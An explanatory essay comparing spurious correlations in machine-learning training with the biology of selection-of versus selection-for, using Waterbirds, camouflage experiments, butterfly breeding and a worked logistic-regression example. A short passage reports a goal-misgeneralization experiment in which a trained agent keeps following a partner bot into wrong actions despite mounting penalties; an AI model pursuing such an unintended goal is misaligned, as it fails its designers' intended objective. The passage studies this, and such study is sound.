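# Breaking correlations in training data, and whether training then selects for the intended feature

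## Features that always occur together, and what it means to select for one of them

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label. Suppose a designer trains one to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds, using photographs in which every waterbird has water behind it and every landbird has land. The classifier does very well on new photographs of the same sort, but it labels a duck in a bamboo forest "landbird". The training labels were all correct. A classifier could get every one right by using either the bird or the background, and training produced one that relied on the background.

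Such a classifier is a *model*, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine the label it gives each picture. *Training* sets the weights. A training program runs the model on labelled examples, computes a *loss*, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. The *gradient* is the list of how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight. *Ordinary training*, technically called empirical risk minimization, lowers the average loss over all the training examples.

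A *feature* is any property of the input that a model's output might respond to. The *intended feature* is the one the designer wants the model to respond to, here the kind of bird. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, correlates with the right answer in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. Two features are *coextensive* in a set of cases if every case has both or neither. A *separating case* is an example in which the intended and spurious features point to different answers, like the duck in the forest.

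*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that combines bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which reuses the data, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Sagawa and colleagues count 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) also tested training data in which every bird matched its background. It grouped the test images by label and background and reported *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds scored 91.9%, compared with 73.8% for one trained with a 95% match and 38.4% for one trained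 with a 100% match.

Even 38.4% is too high for a classifier that reads only the background, which would get nearly every separating case wrong. And when Kirichenko and colleagues put the birds on plain grey, the network from the fully matched data reached 94%. It could recognize the birds, then, and still let the background overrule them. (Some of that ability may date from before the experiment, since the network had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs.)

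Why a complete match is special takes one line of algebra. Write the average loss of a model *m* over *n* training examples as

L(m) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(m(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong output. The formula contains the model's outputs and the labels, and nothing about how the model arrived at its outputs. Now let *f* label by the bird and *g* by the background. If the two features are coextensive in the training data, then f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) for every *i*, and so L(f) = L(g), whatever the penalty. A million more pictures of the same kind would leave the two tied.

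Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) state in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that the training data alone give insufficient reason to prefer one function over another among those whose expected loss is below some small threshold. In their example, the training data show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the label of a single cow in the desert is enough to choose between an animal classifier and a background classifier. They also mention that many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the people it is meant for.

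When two functions have equally low loss, which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the weights. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that it also depends on the model's *inductive biases*, meaning whatever in its design and training makes some functions easier to reach than others. These biases can strongly favor one function. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network to recognize the vehicle in pictures that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit always matched the vehicle in training, and the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%.

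Two papers from June 2026 partly explain why training can strongly favour the simpler of two features even when models using either one would reach the same low loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tracks a network's outputs during training on Waterbirds and finds that the response to the background settles much sooner than the response to the bird. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves, for a small two-layer network, that a simple spurious feature competes with a more complicated intended one and eventually suppresses it.

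### Selection of and selection for

Biology has an older version of this puzzle. In the 1980s, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished *selection of* from *selection for* and illustrated the difference with a toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy holds balls of three sizes and has several disks across its inside, with large holes in the top disk and smaller ones further down. All the big balls are red, all the medium ones yellow and all the small ones green. Shaking the toy sends the small green balls to the bottom and leaves the big red ones on top. Every ball at the bottom is both small and green, so there has been selection of small balls and also selection of green balls. But the balls got there because they are small, and their colour had no effect, so there has been selection for small size and none for greenness.

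Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, retold the example with marbles and a filter whose holes are all round. The round marbles are red and the square ones are some other colour, so only red marbles come through. In a passage Sober quotes in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), Fodor grants that a green round marble would have gone through if there had been one. Such a marble would separate shape from colour, and the structure of the filter determines whether it would pass even though nobody ever drops one in.

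Selection *of* a trait occurs when the trait becomes more common in a selection process, for whatever reason. Selection *for* a trait occurs when it becomes more common because having it caused success, which in biology means surviving and reproducing. The standard example is the heart. Animals with hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, and animals without hearts do neither, so if hearts spread through a population, pumping and thumping spread to exactly the same degree. Both traits are selected, but only pumping is selected for, because it kept the animals alive. Useless traits often spread alongside useful ones in biology. One gene may have two effects, only one of them useful, or a useless gene may sit beside a useful one on a chromosome and spread with it.

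Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of selection should require causation by particular traits. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler discusses an example from Sober in which disease kills more of one type of animal and predators kill more of another, but the two types have equal overall chances of survival. Neither type is fitter, so a definition based only on overall fitness implies that no selection is occurring. Jeler takes this as a reason to define selection trait by trait. A training loss is similar to overall fitness because it combines the effects of every feature into a single number.

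### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's objection

With the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Fodor turned the distinction against the theory of natural selection itself in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Neither man doubted evolution or common descent. Their complaint was that the theory needs selection for and has no right to it. Sober sets out the argument, for two coextensive traits T and T*, in four premises:

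1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then certain counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened in other circumstances) must be true. Roughly: had T and T* come apart, T would have spread and T* would not.
2. If those counterfactuals are true, then either natural selection is an agent with a mind, or there are laws about selection for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for.

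It follows that there is never selection for T without selection for T*. Pumping and thumping would be on a par.

The second premise is odd, but animal breeding makes it easier to follow. Breeders who select for better wool or more milk often get curly tails and floppy ears as well. We can find out which trait they were selecting for by asking them, but natural selection has no breeder to ask. A law could also settle which trait was selected for, since a law covers cases that never came up. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think biology has no laws of the right kind, because whether a trait helps a creature depends too much on the creature's other traits and where it lives.

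In their replies to critics in the 2011 paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini write that there is a fact about whether the heart's pumping or its thumping keeps animals alive. Many reviewers had taken the book to deny this, a denial they call preposterous. They write that science can find the fact, most obviously by suppressing one candidate cause and seeing whether the effect persists. They deny that natural selection, as Darwin's theory describes it, can do anything similar, because it involves no experiments and no examination of the animal's insides. It depends only on the correlation between traits and reproductive success, which is the same for coextensive traits.

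Sober accepts the first and third premises. His main reply is that the objection misunderstands what kind of concept selection-for is. "Selection-for is a causal concept," he wrote in 2008. On his account, selection for T means that having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Anyone who grants that pumping caused survival and thumping did not has already granted that there was selection for pumping. Nothing further is needed from a mind or a law. Biologists who separate traits by experiment, in the field or the laboratory, discover a causal fact that was already true.

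Sober offers a dilemma about laws. R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio implies that when males outnumber females in a randomly mating population, and sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, there will be selection for producing daughters. This generalization supports counterfactuals, but when stated carefully it is also a mathematical truth, which holds whatever the world is like. If mathematical truths can be laws, the fourth premise is false. If only empirical generalizations can be laws, the second premise is false, because something other than a law supports the counterfactuals.

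Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer both points. They say the law of gravity mentions only masses and distances, whereas a law of evolutionary success would have to mention each kind of creature and each kind of environment. They admit that this makes such laws improbable but not impossible. Their sharper reply is to the causal definition. If "selected for" means "caused reproductive success", then saying that a trait succeeded because it was selected for explains nothing.

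We usually want to explain why nearly every animal of some kind now has a heart, and "Pumping blood kept their ancestors alive" does so without circularity. The charge of circularity would be damaging if we were trying to explain success instead. Sober has the stronger argument on whether "selection for" exists. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right about a narrower point, which Sober never disputed. When two traits always occur together, success raises the frequency of both alike, so we cannot tell from their frequencies alone which trait caused the success.

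### The same question about training

Several writers have applied this vocabulary to machine learning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes the training of language models as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights is its role in lowering the loss. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on a forum for AI safety research, divides a model into "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does, and counts a pattern as selected when it gains influence. Its sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that quite different motivations can produce identical behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) acknowledges that the variations in gradient descent follow the gradient and are not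 purely random, so it is debatable whether gradient descent is selection at all.

Unlike a heart's thumping, which never helped any animal, reading the background helps a network, because it yields the right label every time on the fully matched photographs. The kind of bird and the kind of background always occur together in the *data*, but reading the bird and reading the background are traits that a *model* might have in any proportion, and on those data they are equally fit. By Sober's causal definition, training selected for whichever trait lowered the network's loss. That was reading backgrounds in a network that came to read backgrounds, and reading birds in one that came to read birds, even if both had the same photographs and the same loss, and regardless of what the designer wanted.

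A closer parallel from biology is the frog, which snaps at small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, these were usually flies. Philosophers who explain mental content by evolutionary function have long disagreed about whether the frog's visual state represents a fly or a dark moving spot. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) examines the usual argument for flies, which is that the mechanism would never have evolved if dark spots had come with pellets instead, so there was selection for detecting flies. Goode and Griffiths objected that there would also have been no selection for catching flies if flies had done frogs no good, so by the same reasoning every representation in every animal would mean "something good for fitness". Artiga holds that both sides misapply Sober's distinction. Whoever is right, it is just as easy to redescribe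 what the classifier was selected to detect, first as the bird rather than the background, and then as "whatever gets the label right". That last description fits every successful model, so it doesn't help predict what any of them will do with a duck in a forest.

Talk of the "target" of training tends to run together three things:

- **What the objective rewards.** This is a matter of the loss or reward as written. With the birds, it is agreement with the labels.
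- **What training selected for.** This is a causal claim about the past: which feature the model came to use because using it lowered the loss.
- **What the trained model follows.** This is a fact about the finished model, and separating cases bring it out.

Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that separates following a partner from visiting places in the right order, two features that had always occurred together in training. An agent in a simulated world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that always visited them in that order. When the experimenters later swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept following it as the penalties accumulated, although the agent's inputs included the reward it was receiving. The trained agent follows its partner, even though the objective rewarded the right order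 both before and after the swap. It is less clear what training selected for. Following the partner did cause the agent's success, but only because the partner was using the right order, and the agent's later behaviour does not by itself settle whether "following" or "the right order" describes what earned the reward. Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goals through behaviour, so that an agent in training can have several goals at once, all consistent with what it does.

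Designers who notice that two features always occur together can try to separate them by editing the examples, varying the environments or changing the objective. Does breaking the correlation change what training favours? If the new model gets the duck in the forest right, what does that show about the feature that training selected for?

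## How biologists separate correlated traits

When two traits always spread together, a biologist can test the selection that is already happening by creating individuals or surroundings in which the traits are separated and seeing how the individuals fare. Alternatively, the biologist can change the regime, meaning the conditions that determine which individuals succeed, so that one trait is beneficial without the other. The two methods are easy to confuse because both involve separating cases, but only a change of regime replaces the existing selection process, and the new process may favour something the old one never did.

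### Testing selection with plasticine mice

Mice on the sand dunes of Florida's coast have pale coats, while mice of the same species in fields further inland are dark brown. The usual explanation is camouflage, since a mouse that matches the ground is harder for an owl or a fox to see. But pale mice might also differ from dark ones in how they smell, how active they are or how they flee, and any of these could affect which mice get eaten. Biologists watching wild mice also can't easily separate the effect of being pale from the effect of matching the ground, because pale mice live on pale ground.

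Vignieri, Larson and Hoekstra (2010), in *The Selective Advantage of Crypsis in Mice*, dealt with both problems. They made 250 plasticine mice from moulds of real specimens and painted half of them pale and half dark. The models were otherwise identical, so a pale one could not smell or behave differently from a dark one. Then they put both kinds on both soils. Each row contained 14 pale and 14 dark models in random order, ten metres apart, and stayed out for three days. There were 32 rows in all. The plasticine never hardened, so it kept the marks of teeth and beaks, and the experimenters could count the attacks:

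| | Pale soil (beach) | Dark soil (inland) |
|---|---|---|
| Pale models | 2 | 16 |
| Dark models | 5 | 5 |

Of the 28 attacks, 21 (75%) fell on models that did not match the ground. Predators also attacked more pale models than dark ones (18 against 10), but if paleness itself were dangerous, pale models should have done worse on both soils, and they did better on the beach. If Vignieri and colleagues had worked only inland, every pale model would have been mismatched, and either paleness or mismatch could have explained the 16 attacks on pale models against 5 on dark ones.

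The experiment recorded only 28 attacks. The 75% figure differs significantly from an even split (P = 0.01), but a comparison of how long the models survived just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.056). The two explanations predict different results on the beach, but only seven attacks happened there, partly because wildlife managers control predators to protect endangered mice. If the beach predators had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would come up nearly half the time. Four of the 16 attacks on pale models inland were in a single row, so they may not have been independent. Vignieri and colleagues also report that beach models much *lighter* than the sand around them did worse, as expected if predators respond to mismatch, but only two pale models on the beach were attacked.

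These models serve the same purpose as the green round marble in Fodor's example. No wild pale mouse is guaranteed to smell and behave exactly like a dark one, so the experimenters made a model that was and exposed it to predators. If Sober is right, they were discovering a causal fact that was already true before the experiment.

This result describes predators today, however. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, discusses the biologist Alan Grafen's distinction between asking why red deer have such big antlers and asking whether genes for antler size are changing in frequency now. To conclude that beach mice *became* pale because of camouflage, we have to assume that predators hunted in the past roughly as they do now. That assumption is reasonable for owls, but the models don't test it.

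### Live mice on two soils

Barrett, Laurent and colleagues ran a larger test with live deer mice in Nebraska, where pale sand hills border darker soil. They reported it in *The fitness consequences of genetic variation in wild populations of mice* (2018) and published it the following year as *Linking a mutation to survival in wild mice* (2019). They caught 481 mice, half from pale soil and half from dark, and released them into six large enclosures, three on each soil. The enclosures kept out walking predators but not flying ones. After about three months, 45% of the mice were still alive on average.

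Mice with brighter backs survived better in all three pale enclosures and worse in all three dark ones. Barrett and colleagues also measured four other pigment traits, such as the brightness of the belly and the pattern on the tail. They found no significant directional selection on these, except on one belly measurement in one enclosure. The five traits were already only weakly correlated in the wild population, so many mice had a bright back without, say, a bright belly, which made it easier to separate the traits' effects.

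A live mouse with a bright back may also differ in other ways that nobody measured, a problem that the plasticine models avoided. The experimenters also did not measure what killed the mice. They saw owls hunting at the sites eight times in 70 nights and inferred that owls were responsible. Netting some of the enclosures against birds would have tested this directly, because if owls were responsible, a matching back should have given no advantage under the nets.

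In the same study, Barrett and colleagues also had to separate correlated mutations. Mutations that sit close together on a chromosome stay together within a generation, so when one affects survival, its neighbours change in frequency too. One mutation that might have affected survival, a small deletion in the *Agouti* gene, became rarer in all three dark enclosures. To test the deletion by itself, they put a version of the gene with the deletion into some laboratory mice and a version without it into others. The mice with the deletion had lighter coats. This separates the deletion's effect on colour from its neighbours' effects, but the evidence that the deletion affects survival still depends on the colour results from the enclosures.

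### What regression can and cannot separate

Most biologists who study selection in the wild cannot make their own animals. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a statistical method that uses the variation already present in a population. They fit an equation of the form

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + ε,

where *w* is an individual's relative fitness (its survival or number of offspring, divided by the population average), the *z*'s are its measured traits, α is a constant and ε is whatever the traits leave unexplained. Each β is a *selection gradient*. It estimates how much fitness changes with one trait among individuals that are alike in the others.

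Another quantity, the *selection differential* s, is the change in a trait's average that selection produces within a generation. If P is the matrix of variances and covariances among the traits, the two are related by

s = Pβ, and so β = P⁻¹s.

Roughly speaking, the selection differential measures selection *of* a trait, including the effects of selection on traits correlated with it. The selection gradient is meant to measure selection *for* the trait.

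A trait's differential and gradient can even have opposite signs. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2001) goes through an example from Lande and Arnold, in which a storm left 94 bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of them alive. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the bugs as a whole, with a differential of −0.06 standard deviations, but the gradient for thorax size was +0.58. A large thorax apparently helped, but bugs with large thoraxes tended to have large wings (correlation 0.71), and the gradient for wing size was −0.74. The wings therefore contributed 0.71 × (−0.74), or about −0.53, to the thorax's differential. Two other body parts contributed a total of −0.12. Adding these to 0.58 gives −0.07, which matches the reported −0.06 apart from rounding.

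This works because some bugs had a large thorax and small wings. Suppose instead that two traits, each measured in standard deviations, have correlation *r*. The formula for the first gradient becomes

β₁ = (s₁ − r s₂) / (1 − r²).

If the traits are perfectly correlated, then r = 1 and s₁ = s₂, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The data determine only the sum β₁ + β₂. If hearts had a combined gradient of 0.5, we could assign all of it to pumping or all of it to thumping, and the equation would fit equally well. Measuring more animals would not help, just as adding more matched photographs did not. When the correlation is nearly perfect, we can estimate each gradient, but imprecisely. At r = 0.95, the standard error of each gradient is about three times what it would be with uncorrelated traits. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* (Mitchell-Olds and Shaw, 1987) names such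 extreme correlation as one of two serious obstacles to working out what selection acts on.

Their other obstacle is anything that affects fitness but is missing from the equation. Svensson's example is a bird species in which males with longer tails get more mates. Females might prefer long tails, or healthy males might both grow long tails and attract females for some other reason. A regression that leaves out health will show an effect of tail length in either case. In 1982 Malte Andersson separated tail length from health in the long-tailed widowbird, an African species, by cutting the tails of some males and gluing extra length onto others. The males with longer tails still got more mates, which showed that tail length itself affected mating success.

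Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) recommend a more elaborate statistical method, path analysis, in which the biologist first draws a diagram of which variables affect which and then estimates the strength of each effect. In a study of wild radish that they describe, producing more pollen grains had a small negative direct effect on how many seeds a plant fathered, but a rather large positive effect through visiting insects. An ordinary regression on the plant's traits would have combined the two effects. The diagram is still a hypothesis, and they want experiments to test the targets of selection it suggests.

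Dobson, Pick and colleagues propose a newer method in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*. When biologists have measured the same animals repeatedly, they can compare the slope of fitness on a trait between individuals with the slope within one individual over time. If the trait itself affects fitness, the two slopes should agree. A disagreement suggests that something else is involved. Agreement still does not prove causation, and Dobson and colleagues point out that the number of unknown confounders in the wild is in theory unlimited.

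Michael Wade and Susan Kalisz argued in 1990 that biologists should manipulate the environment as well as the traits. Changing a trait shows whether it affects fitness but not why, because the reason depends on the animal's surroundings. The plasticine experiment had to vary both colour and soil. Paint separated colour from smell and behaviour, and a second soil separated being pale from matching the ground.

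Caruso, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *What Are the Environmental Determinants of Phenotypic Selection?*, collected experiments of the kind Wade and Kalisz had called for. They found that selection varied more between experimental treatments than between places or years in observational studies. They suggest that experiments can expose populations to conditions that are rare in the wild, and so reveal relationships that observation would miss. This helps biologists learn what selection depends on, but an experimenter who changes the surroundings enough is testing a new selection process instead of the original one.

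### Changing the regime

Animal breeders set up new selection processes on purpose. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) reports selection experiments on the tropical butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, whose wings carry rows of eyespots, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. A butterfly with one large eyespot tends to have other large ones, and a butterfly with one mostly black eyespot tends to have other mostly black ones. For the two pairs of eyespots in the experiments, the starting correlations were 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour. The genetic correlations, which reflect the inherited part of the resemblance, were 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour.

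The experimenters bred some lines for eyespots that matched, such as two large ones or two black ones, and others for eyespots that differed, with one large and one small, or one black and one gold. They kept two separate lines for each combination and continued for ten generations. In the first generation they measured 1,056 females for colour and 2,254 for size. In each generation they let only the most extreme females breed, usually 40 per line.

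When selection pushed both eyespots in the same direction, size and colour both responded quickly. When it pushed them in opposite directions, the lines selected for size soon produced combinations of large and small eyespots that the original population had not contained, and they changed about as fast as the lines in which both eyespots grew or shrank together. The lines selected for colour produced no new combinations. For a given amount of selection, eyespot colours changed by 0.095 to 0.191 units when selection pushed them the same way, and by at most 0.038 when it pushed them apart. Some of the lines showed no significant response.

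The starting correlations were too similar to explain this, so Allen and colleagues look for the explanation in how eyespots develop. In the pupa, a cluster of cells at the centre of each future eyespot releases a signal that weakens as it spreads outward. Surrounding cells turn black where the signal is strong, gold where it is weaker, and the wing's background colour beyond that. The amount of signal a cluster releases determines the size of its eyespot, and each cluster can release a different amount. The proportion of black to gold depends on the thresholds at which the surrounding cells respond, and these seem to be the same across much of the wing. Selection that changes a threshold therefore makes both eyespots blacker or both more golden.

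Allen and colleagues have some direct evidence for the shared threshold. Pricking a pupal wing in the right place makes an extra eyespot grow there. These extra eyespots were blacker in butterflies from the lines bred for two black eyespots than in those from the lines bred for two gold ones, although the breeders had never selected on that part of the wing. There is also evidence against the difference between size and colour being due to the use of different wings. The selected sizes were on the forewing and the selected colours on the hindwing, but selecting for different sizes on the forewing also separated the sizes of the corresponding eyespots on the hindwing. Allen and colleagues could not exclude some other explanations. For instance, the original stock might by chance have contained rare genetic variants useful for separating sizes and none for separating colours.

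A survey of related species found that the colours of the two main forewing eyespots can evolve separately, a possibility that ten generations of breeding from one stock could not rule out. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, measured 1,249 specimens from 288 species and subspecies. The colours were tightly correlated almost everywhere except in *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar in which most species have a much wider yellow ring on the rear eyespot than on the front one.

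To find out what had changed, Brattström and colleagues took the signalling cells from the rear eyespot of *Heteropsis* pupae and moved them forward on the wing, reporting results from 473 pupae. Near the front, the transplanted cells produced an eyespot with a narrow yellow ring. Where their signal spread backward across a particular vein, the ring became wide. So the rear of the wing had evolved its own response to an unchanged signal. This fits Allen and colleagues' explanation for their failed lines, since the eyespots' colours diverged in *Heteropsis* once the response stopped being uniform across the wing.

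The breeders replaced natural selection with their own rule, so their success with size and failure with colour don't show why the eyespots resembled each other in the first place, or what natural selection had favoured in the animals' ancestors.

### The counterpart in training

In the training of a network, what corresponds to a trait is a *disposition* to respond to a feature of the input, not the feature itself. With that in place, the rest of the comparison is fairly direct:

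| Biology | Training |
|---|---|
| An animal | A model with particular weights |
| A trait, such as a pale coat | A disposition to respond to an input feature, such as labelling by the background |
| Survival and reproduction | Low loss |
| The regime: soil and predators, or a breeder's rule | The training data and the objective |
| Testing: pale and dark models on both soils | Showing a finished classifier a duck in a forest |
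| Changing the regime: breeding for one large and one small eyespot | Training on photographs in which birds and backgrounds no longer match |
| Shared machinery: one colour threshold for much of the wing | Computations in the network that serve both dispositions |

A designer can test a finished classifier by showing it a thousand pictures of ducks in forests and recording its answers. Adding the same pictures to the training set instead changes the training, so the resulting classifier comes from a different selection process.

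The parallel is looser for testing than the table suggests. The plasticine mice experiment measured the behaviour of predators, which do the selecting, while the duck in the forest tests the classifier, which selection produced. A closer equivalent would be to build two models, one that labels by the bird and one that labels by the background, and compare their losses on the original training photographs. If bird and background always match in those photographs, the two losses will be equal.

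The parallel is closer for changing the regime. Kirichenko and colleagues got a better bird classifier by using evenly mixed backgrounds, much as Allen and colleagues got eyespots of different sizes by breeding new lines. The improvement shows what the mixed photographs favoured, but it is not evidence of what fully matched photographs had selected for in a network trained on those. The eyespot colours are also a reason not to expect new data to work every time. Two pairs of traits with nearly the same correlation responded in opposite ways to the same kind of selection, because of mechanisms inside the wing that the correlations did not reveal. Similarly, knowing how often birds and backgrounds match is not enough for a designer to predict how easily training can strengthen one response without the other, because that also depends on the network.

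## What exceptions in the data do to the loss and the gradient

If every bird in the training photographs matches its background, a designer can add some exceptions, which are separating cases like the duck in the forest. A model with only two weights is small enough for us to work out exactly what the exceptions change.

### Two features and two weights

Let the label y be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The intended feature x₁ always equals y. The spurious feature x₂ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. *Logistic regression* gives each example a score, ax₁ + bx₂, and predicts the label that has the same sign as the score. Multiplying the score by y gives the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the model is more confident. An example with margin m has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)). The margin is a + b when the features agree and a − b on an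 exception, so the average loss is

L(a, b) = p ln(1 + e^(−(a+b))) + (1 − p) ln(1 + e^(−(a−b))).

At p = 1, the second term vanishes and the loss depends only on the sum a + b. Weights of 3 and 0 therefore give the same loss as weights of 0 and 3. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, and the duck in the forest gets a score of zero.

Any p below 1 breaks the tie, but at first only slightly. Starting from zero, the first gradient step changes a by 0.5 and b by p − 0.5, each multiplied by the step size. At p = 0.95 the changes are 0.5 and 0.45, and at p = 0.5 the step leaves b, the weight on the spurious feature, at zero. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies this first change in b, proportional to 2p − 1, as the point at which training absorbs the spurious correlation.

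After that the weights separate. The agreeing examples push only on a + b and the exceptions only on a − b, and each group pushes less as its own margin grows. With p = 0.95 and steps of size 1, the weights develop like this:

| Steps | Intended weight a | Spurious weight b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 6.06 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 |

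The spurious weight b levels off because the two groups' gradients on it cancel. When the intended weight a is large, this happens at p e^(−(a+b)) = (1 − p) e^(−(a−b)). Dividing out e^(−a) leaves b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.47 for p = 0.95. The intended weight has no such limit, because raising it lowers the loss on every example.

This is a case of a general result proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). When some linear classifier gets every training example right, the weights in logistic regression grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The direction of the weights approaches that of the *max-margin* classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In our example that classifier has a = 1 and b = 0, so it ignores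 the spurious feature.

Training takes a very long time to get there, however. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the ratio of the spurious weight to the intended one shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps, and more slowly when p is higher. In the example above, b falls to a fifth of a after about 4,000 steps and to a tenth after about 6 million. The number of steps the exceptions take to reach a given margin is also inversely proportional to their share of the data. One exception in a million would break the tie, but training would take about 50,000 times as many steps to reach that margin as with one in twenty.

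Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether this slowness matters in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious signal that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the contradicting one ten to one. Repeating examples doesn't change the max-margin classifier, so any effect had to come from how training proceeded. Networks trained on the imbalanced data relied more on the spurious signal, for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

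### Rare exceptions and balanced data

Suppose that the intended feature is right only 90% of the time instead of always, perhaps because leaves hide some of the birds, and that its errors are independent of the background's given the label. The loss now has a minimum at finite weights, ln 9 (2.20) on the intended feature and ln 19 (2.94) on the spurious one.

The background, which is the spurious feature, gets a larger weight than the bird because it is more reliable. When the two disagree, the model follows the background and is right 68% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 95%, compared with 90% for a model that uses only the bird. Ordinary training has worked here, since no other use of these two features would be more accurate on data of this kind. More data of the same kind would not substantially change the weights. But the model's accuracy drops to 50% if the designer uses it where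 backgrounds are random.

A 5% rate of exceptions therefore eventually makes the spurious feature unimportant if the intended feature is perfect, but if the intended feature is noisy, the exceptions only affect how much the model relies on the spurious one. Only balanced data (p = 0.5) remove all the information the background carries about the label, so that the best spurious weight is zero whether or not the intended feature is noisy. Going from no exceptions to 5% breaks the coextension but leaves most of the incentive to use the spurious feature in place.

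### When the spurious feature is easier to learn

The two-weight model never gets an exception wrong, because a is larger than b from the first step on. Real networks get many wrong, partly because the spurious feature is often easier to learn. We can imitate this by letting x₂ take the values +2 and −2. This doubles the first push on b to 0.9, and b also multiplies a larger input, so after one step of size 1 the spurious feature contributes 1.8 to the score and the intended feature contributes 0.5. The model then gets every exception wrong and must correct this in later steps.

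*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves a similar condition for networks under a linear approximation to their training. Early on, the network learns the spurious feature faster if that feature's strength times the same factor, 2p − 1, exceeds the intended feature's strength.

A spurious feature that the model learns first slows the learning of the intended one. Suppose the two-weight model has learned only the background, so a = 0 and b is at its best value for that case, ln 19. The agreeing examples already have a low loss, so each adds little to the gradient, and there are few exceptions. The size of the gradient on a is now 0.095, down from 0.5 at the start, a factor of 0.19. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general factor for networks, 4p(1 − p), which is 0.19 at p = 0.95 and 0.04 at p = 0.99.

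They also ran experiments on *parity*, which is whether a list of +1s and −1s contains an even or an odd number of −1s. A parity over more entries is harder to learn. In a typical run, the intended feature was the parity of ten entries and the spurious feature was the parity of four others. A two-layer network with 100 neurons trained on fresh examples at every step. The network took longer to learn the intended feature when the correlation was stronger or the spurious feature was simpler. The delay was small until the correlation reached some threshold, and then it grew suddenly. Yet even at p = 0.99, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly.

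The network kept the spurious feature after learning the intended one, at least when the correlation was strong. Separate groups of neurons carried the two features, and the spurious group persisted through long training at p = 0.9 but faded at about p = 0.6. Qiu and colleagues explain the persistence with a loss of the same form as L(a, b) above. They write that the best spurious weight goes to zero as the intended weight grows without limit, but minimizing their formula gives ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) again rather than zero, so the persistence is less surprising than they suggest. Their analysis assumes that the two groups of neurons are already separate and that the network has learned the spurious feature.

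*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* needs no such assumptions, and follows a two-layer network from its random starting weights. Each input is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two entries, meaning it depends on whether they differ, so neither entry is informative without the other. The third entry matches the label in all but a small share of examples, and the remaining entries are noise. The theorem describes the network after it has seen roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third entry were uninformative. By then, as d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third entry matches the label and 0% on the exceptions.

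In the proof, the responses to the third entry and to XOR both grow exponentially at first, but the third entry gets a head start that increases with d, because a single entry gives the network a clear direction from the beginning. The network soon fits the agreeing examples with large margins, and they then contribute so little to the gradient that the response to XOR almost stops growing.

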